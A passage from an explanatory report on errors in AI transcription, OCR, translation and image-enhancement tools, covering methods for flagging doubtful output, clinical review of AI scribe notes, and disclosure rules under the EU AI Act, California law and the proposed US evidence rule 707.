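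The model learned almost nothing from the reward alone, because it rarely produced a usable bracket to reward. The researchers therefore ran an existing model on damaged pages, compared its transcripts with the correct text, and put brackets around its errors. They trained the new model on these marked transcripts first, then used the reward to improve it.

On a test set of artificially damaged book pages, the trained model's word-level F1 score was 0.685. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 scored between 0.04 and 0.21, but they had not been trained for this task and are now old. A simpler method, which marked words where the original model's probabilities were widely spread, scored 0.41. The trained model transcribed about as accurately as the original.

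According to the summary, the brackets caught 62% of the wrong words. Together with the F1 score, this implies that about 77% of the bracketed words were wrong. On a page of 100 words with 16 errors, roughly the model's average, the brackets would contain about ten wrong words and three correct ones. Six errors would remain among the other 87 words, or about one in 14.

Bracketed words are guesses, so the user still has to check each one against the page and confirm it, correct it or record it as illegible. They should also check important names and amounts outside the brackets, because more than a third of the errors are in unmarked text.

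The brackets mark words that are probably wrong. Under the training rules, a blurred word gets no bracket if the model guesses it correctly from context. He et al. based their rule on legibility instead, so their model also marks letters that are blurred but still readable. An unmarked correct guess may suit someone searching an archive, but a historian quoting a document may need to know that the word was a guess.

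Training on blurred pages also may not help with silent rewriting. Lee and colleagues distinguish this problem from the one tested by He and colleagues, whose test hides characters without changing them. A model that turns a clearly printed "prbolem" into "problem" may not be uncertain about the word. For such words, telling the model to copy the text verbatim is a more direct fix, though an incomplete one.

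### Confidence highlighting in transcripts

Many speech recognisers give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an editor can underline the words with low scores. This works only if wrong words tend to have lower scores than right ones.

In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine speech recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. For each transcript, they chose the confidence cut-off that best separated right words from wrong ones. Depending on the recogniser, the scores flagged 36% to 64% of the errors on average, and 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. A real product would probably do worse, because finding the best cut-off requires the correct transcript.

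They then asked 36 German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings. Each person worked with no words underlined, with about 4% underlined, and with 13% to 21% underlined. The corrections reduced the word error rate by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, and the differences were not significant.

Highlighting did affect which words people changed. With the lighter version, participants' odds of changing an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. Since the total did not improve, the underlining may have drawn attention away from other errors, though the underlined errors may also have been easier to spot. Earlier research that Kuhn and colleagues cite found that markup could draw attention towards or away from errors. An older dictation study, Vertanen and Kristensson's *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), also found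 no overall benefit from red underlining.

Participants in the German experiment could not replay the audio. The researchers left out replay so that differences in effort would not hide the effect of the highlighting, but this limits what the experiment shows. An underline might be more useful in an editor where clicking the doubtful word plays it again.

Fluent inventions are harder for confidence displays to flag. A score can reflect how predictable a word is as well as how clearly someone said it, so an invented "thank you" may score highly. Even the detectors that use Whisper's internal values missed about four in ten hallucinations on difficult speech. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that the usual confidence signals also missed errors in models that answer questions about text in images. A small detector trained on the model's internal values did better, averaging 82.5% accuracy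 in deciding when the model should decline to answer. In *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), Kaltchenko used GPT-4o's token probabilities to map likely errors in scanned mathematical pages, but this was a proof of concept and was not tested with users.

*Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes another signal, disagreement between recognisers, for choosing which parts of a medical transcript a person should check. This could expose an invention that only one recogniser makes, but it would miss a stock phrase that several insert at the same point. That could happen because the models in *HALAS* shared some of these phrases.

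Confidence scores can help users find errors when the interface uses them to control playback speed. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), participants listened to a spoken version of their transcribed speech. Slowing the audio only where the recogniser was uncertain made them 12% better at detecting errors, in relative terms, than slowing all of it. They also needed 11% less time to listen and decide. The slower speech made the doubtful words easier to check, which an underline does not do.

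### Keeping the original in reach

A link to the original lets the user check a passage without relying on the model's confidence. If each line of a transcript plays the matching few seconds of audio, the user can hear at once that a sentence was invented over silence. *Confides* (2024) combines an audio player with an editable transcript that underlines each word to show its confidence score. The user still has to decide which lines to play, since checking an hour-long interview in full takes an hour.

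For scanned pages, the software needs to record where on the page each line came from. Heidenreich, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *GutenOCR*, trained vision-language models to return a box around each line or paragraph along with its text. The user can also ask where a phrase appears. Training more than doubled the larger model's combined score for reading and locating text. Editing software could use the boxes to show a strip of the page above each line of the transcript, which would make errors such as "Portuguese" for "Portapique" easy to see. It could also shade any text on the page outside the boxes to show lines that the model had skipped.

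Users can likewise check an enhanced photograph against the unprocessed original, as the Westbrook police found. This helps less when the original is too blurry to confirm the added detail, as with the Pixel's zoom.

Clinical notes and other summaries need links to their sources, and the linked passages may share few words. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes summaries in which each phrase links to the relevant passage in the source. Some readers started with the summary and followed its links, and others started with the source. The study used one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question, so it provides limited evidence for medical use.

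In a clinical note, the statement "no masses found" should link to the part of the transcript where the doctor described the examination and, where possible, to the same point in the recording. If there was no examination, there is no suitable passage to link to. However, a language model that chooses the links could attach a false statement to a passage that merely sounds related, and a busy doctor might take the link itself as proof.

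In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, with charts of the patient's data beside the matching text. They found the information easy to locate, but their reviews took as long as before because they were responsible for the whole report and still checked all of it.

### Fitting the check into the time saved

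*Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that official guidance documents on AI scribes agree most clearly that clinicians should check the notes, but differ on what the check should detect. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept what software produces, makes these checks less effective.

Doctors have little time for additional checks. The American study found a saving of 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, a figure that *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* also cites. For a doctor with 20-minute appointments, that is 40 seconds per note. The saving presumably already accounts for the review the clinicians were doing, so an additional check of 40 seconds per note would cancel it.

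Some physicians already find editing AI scribes' notes burdensome. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 comments from 279 physicians, some of whom complained of extensive editing to correct errors or make notes readable. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a 16-week hospital trial in Australia in which clinicians accepted an average of 58% of scribe outputs without changes. The trial also found some evidence of hallucinations. As with the unedited notes at Davis, the acceptance rate does not show how carefully clinicians read the outputs.

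Software for editing AI-generated consultation notes could put links to the relevant few seconds of audio beside drugs, allergies and examination findings, where invented content is most likely to do harm. A clinician with 40 seconds to check a note could then replay the moment they named a drug and dose, though not the whole 20-minute consultation. The software would still have to let them check the rest of the note, because showing links beside only some entries could make everything else look safe.

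## Disclosure rules for transcription, translation and editing tools

The law now requires some developers to disclose that they use AI, though checking aids such as audio links remain optional. The broadest disclosure rules, in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026 but do not cover most of what conversion tools do.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets Article 50. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But the law firm Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use them as their main reference when judging whether a company has complied. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

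### Telling users and marking output

Under Article 50(1), companies that supply AI systems must make sure people know when they are interacting with one. The aim is to help people decide how far to trust the output and to prevent over-reliance. The duty applies only if the system and the person can exchange information in a conversational or responsive way. The Commission counts chatbots and voice assistants as interactive, but says the duty does not cover automated translation, transcription or auto-completion.

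The disclosure duty can therefore apply to a model in one product but not in another. If someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter, its supplier must make clear that the chatbot is AI, unless this is obvious, but no such duty applies if they paste the letter into a translation app. The duty also protects only the person using the tool. Even under EU law, the British tribunal that received ChatGPT's translation of an Arabic letter would not have been covered, because it got the text from the appellant's lawyers.

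Article 50(2) requires companies whose systems generate or alter text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make a detection tool available. The mark can be invisible, so a reader who wants to know where a text came from may have to run the detector. The duty does not apply to standard editing, to systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, or to some law enforcement uses.

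In its examples, the Commission exempts translations, transcriptions of conversations, sharpening "for enhanced clarity", pixel filling, and image reconstruction inside medical devices. Summaries and substantial changes to a face need a mark. OCR is not named, but it could count as "format conversion", which is exempt. The marking duty does not cover source code, so a coding tool can suggest an invented package without marking its output.

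Systems launched since 2 August have had to mark their output from the start. Older systems had until 2 December to start, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies do not have to mark anything their systems produced before August.

### What changed after the May draft

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published for consultation in May 2026, listed translations among the outputs that would need marks. The law firm Bird & Bird, in a commentary carried by Conventus Law, correctly read the draft as covering single-purpose tools such as "a translation engine", although the paragraph it relied on does not mention translation. The final version dropped this requirement, and Reed Smith, another law firm, lists translations among the new exclusions.

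| Output | May draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Needs a mark | Exempt |
| Summary | Needs a mark | Needs a mark |
| Transcription of a conversation | Not listed | Exempt |
| Sharpening | Exempt if "limited" | Exempt if "for enhanced clarity" |
| Pixel filling | Not listed | Exempt |
| Medical images | Systems that generate or alter them are covered | Reconstruction inside medical devices is exempt |
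| Colour added to a black-and-white picture | Needs a mark | Exempt |
| New material in a picture | Needs a mark if it adds "objects or information" | Needs a mark if an added object or person changes the meaning |

Both versions put translation and transcription tools outside the duty to inform users. The final one added auto-completion.

The last row matters for upscaling because an upscaler with a learned prior adds information that was not in the original picture. The draft, read literally, would have covered this, but the final wording mentions only objects and persons. A generative phone zoom like the Pixel's might now count as pixel filling, though Google attaches a record of AI processing to those photographs anyway.

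### The case for the exemption

If every translated web page carried a label, most readers would learn nothing new from it, since many of them asked for the translation. The European Commission warns that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", where people stop noticing them.

The museum study suggests that such a label would do little. Its visitors knew they were reading a translator's output, but bad translations still misled those who knew little Spanish.

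A label disclosing AI use would also be a very weak warning of errors. At the rate of confirmed hallucinations in the Alibaba study, only about one in every 3,000 labelled translations would contain one, and its label would look the same as the others. The label also wouldn't show which part of a text is wrong, whereas brackets around doubtful words at least show readers where to check.

The Commission's warning about banner blindness concerns the visible notices in Article 50(1). An invisible mark under Article 50(2) can't clutter a page or tire readers, so the warning does not justify exempting translations from that provision. The exemption rests on the idea that a translation leaves the meaning substantially unchanged.

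### When the tool changes the meaning

The exemption is based on the assumption that translation tools preserve meaning. They roughly do most of the time, but Meta's software substantially changed the meaning of Siddaramaiah's condolences for an actress when it translated them into English as an announcement of his own death.

The Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether an alteration is substantial, so a regulator could argue that a translation like Meta's falls outside the exemption. But a company has to decide how to mark output before its system has translated anything. It also can't rely on software to pick out false sentences for marking, because software that could recognise them could also have corrected them. In practice, the company has to apply the exemption to all its translations, including the wrong ones.

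A machine-readable mark probably would not have helped people who saw the post on their phones, since they would have had to look for it. It might have helped a journalist who received a copy of the English text and did not know software had translated it. A visible link to the Kannada post would have been more useful to both, because anyone who read Kannada could then have found the mistake.

Sharpened faces raise the same problem. Sharpening is exempt, but "substantial facial modification" is not. When an upscaler processes a very blurry face, the recorded pixels fit many different faces, so they aren't enough to determine whether it has sharpened the face or substantially modified it. A cautious developer would mark every face its software reconstructs.

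It is unclear how far, if at all, the Commission considered transcription failures. The draft exempted communication aids for people with disabilities, such as synthetic voices, because they do not alter the meaning of what the person expresses. The final version added "transcriptions of conversations" to the start of the same entry and left the reason at the end, so the reason may cover transcripts too or only the aids. If it covers transcripts, it doesn't hold for speech recognition software that produces sentences where the recording is silent.

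### Published text and altered faces

Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use AI professionally to visibly label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

One of the Commission's examples of this exception is a human-reviewed translation of a human-written article. This implies that a newspaper may have to label an unreviewed machine translation, even though the translation software did not have to mark it. The reviewer must examine the substance and check facts, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. For a translation, that presumably requires someone who can read both languages. This rule addresses invented content more directly than a general mark does, because the publisher must either check the text or tell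 readers that AI produced it.

Organisations must also label deep fakes, which the AI Act defines as realistic images, audio or video, generated or altered by AI, that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. A company could therefore publish a deep fake without knowing it if it used an AI-sharpened photograph that showed the wrong face.

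People acting in a purely personal capacity do not have to label anything. The draft would have denied them this exemption for public posts that could affect debate on matters of public interest, such as a deep fake of a mayor. The final version extends the exemption to deep fakes that individuals share on social media. Under these rules, most users who posted enhanced pictures of the suspect in the Kirk shooting would not have had to label them, but the company behind the software might still have had to mark the files.

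### What provenance metadata records and where it is lost

One way to mark a file is to attach provenance metadata, a signed record of how the file was made and edited. For a photograph, the record might show that a phone took the picture and that the phone's software then enlarged it with generative AI. It can also refer to the earlier version of the file. The software signs the record together with a code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later changes the picture without updating the record, the code no longer matches the file.

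A valid signature shows which software or company signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the added detail is correct. For example, the record may list that software enlarged a road sign, but the reader still has to find out whether the sign's wording is real.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old one's metadata, and many websites and messaging services remove metadata when they compress a picture. Copying text from a document into an email normally doesn't copy the document's metadata. A picture without a record may therefore be an untouched photograph or an AI image that has lost its record.

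The Commission describes metadata as "less robust" and accepts it as sufficient only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. The May draft stated more explicitly that no single technique yet met all the legal requirements for marking and detection. According to Faegre Drinker, a voluntary EU code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking. A watermark in an image's pixels can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata.

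Article 50 does not require companies to keep a file's full editing history. It also places no duty on online platforms that only distribute content, though the Commission's guidelines encourage them to preserve marks added by others. A mark that survives helps only if someone acts on it. The Utah sheriff's office published Grok's invented face even though the picture had a visible Grok watermark.

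### California's law on police reports

A narrower California law, section 13663 of the Penal Code, helps readers find what the software wrote. It requires police agencies to have a policy covering official reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each report must list every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must also sign to verify it.

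The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, it applies when AI drafts a narrative from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings, or from an officer's dictated report. It appears not to cover a tool that only transcribes an interview, so it distinguishes transcribing from composing much as the EU does.

Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, cited hallucinations as a reason for it in his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*. The printed statement does little about them, because it is the same on an accurate report and on one that includes dialogue from a television. The record-keeping rules are more useful. Agencies must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. The California Penal Code defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The law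 firm LCW reads the requirement as covering all drafts, but the law's defined term is "first draft".

The digital rights group EFF supported the bill partly because a saved draft lets defence lawyers and judges see which parts the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. Axon's Draft One did not keep its original draft, a gap the bill addresses. If the AI's draft mentions a threat that stays in the final report, a lawyer knows to look for it in the footage. Comparing the draft with the report can't show whether the officer checked that sentence before leaving it in.

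The software must also log who used it, who edited the report and any footage it drew on, according to LCW. The AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, so if an officer corrects something the AI invented, the original wording is not treated as the officer's earlier account.

### A proposed rule for evidence in US federal courts

A US judicial committee has considered a stricter approach, which would require proof that an AI system is reliable before a jury sees its output. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Federal Rule of Evidence 702 may not cover AI output introduced by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The rule already covers an expert who relies on AI, because it requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods.

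Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes the version published in August 2025, which would apply the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. It would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed.

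Some public commenters argued that there was no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that lawyers were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary, since unbiased validation tests might show that a system is reliable.

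In May 2026 the committee revised the text and put off a decision. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and requires the party offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice. Notice is likely to be more useful here than a public label, because the other side has a strong reason to look for errors.

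Rule 707 is therefore not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule was more than three years away at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

Rule 707 would affect only some uses of conversion tools. The defence in *State v. Puloka* called an expert to explain its enhanced video, so Rule 702 would have applied instead in federal court. A machine translation offered by an office assistant is more likely to fall under Rule 707, if a court would treat a human translator as an expert. The revised text defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and does not mention generated content. A lawyer could argue that an upscaled photograph is none of these, although the software produces it by predicting pixels.

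### Guidance on AI scribes

Under the EU's rules, a scribe's transcript is exempt from marking, but the supplier probably has to mark the clinical note, because it selects and rewords what people said and so is closer to a summary. The guidelines do not mention clinical notes. They exempt some internal business documents, but only strictly technical ones that stay inside the organisation, and clinical notes often go to patients or other hospitals.

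A mark on the note would not show where an error began. If the recogniser turned an inaudible answer into an aspirin allergy, the invented allergy would already be in the unmarked transcript. If a doctor then copied the note into a patient's record as plain text, the copy would probably lose the original's metadata.

Official guidance on AI scribes relies mainly on clinicians to review the output. Britain does not treat a summarising scribe as a medical device, on the condition that a clinician reviews its output. Australia distinguishes scribes that only transcribe from those that generate a diagnosis, but software meant only to record a consultation may accidentally invent a diagnosis, which could blur that distinction.

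NHS England requires organisations to audit their notes continually, which deals more directly with failures. If the recordings or transcripts survive, auditors can find that an AI scribe keeps adding examinations that never took place, whatever its supplier says about it. The audits also continue after purchase, unlike the tests Ontario ran during its bidding.
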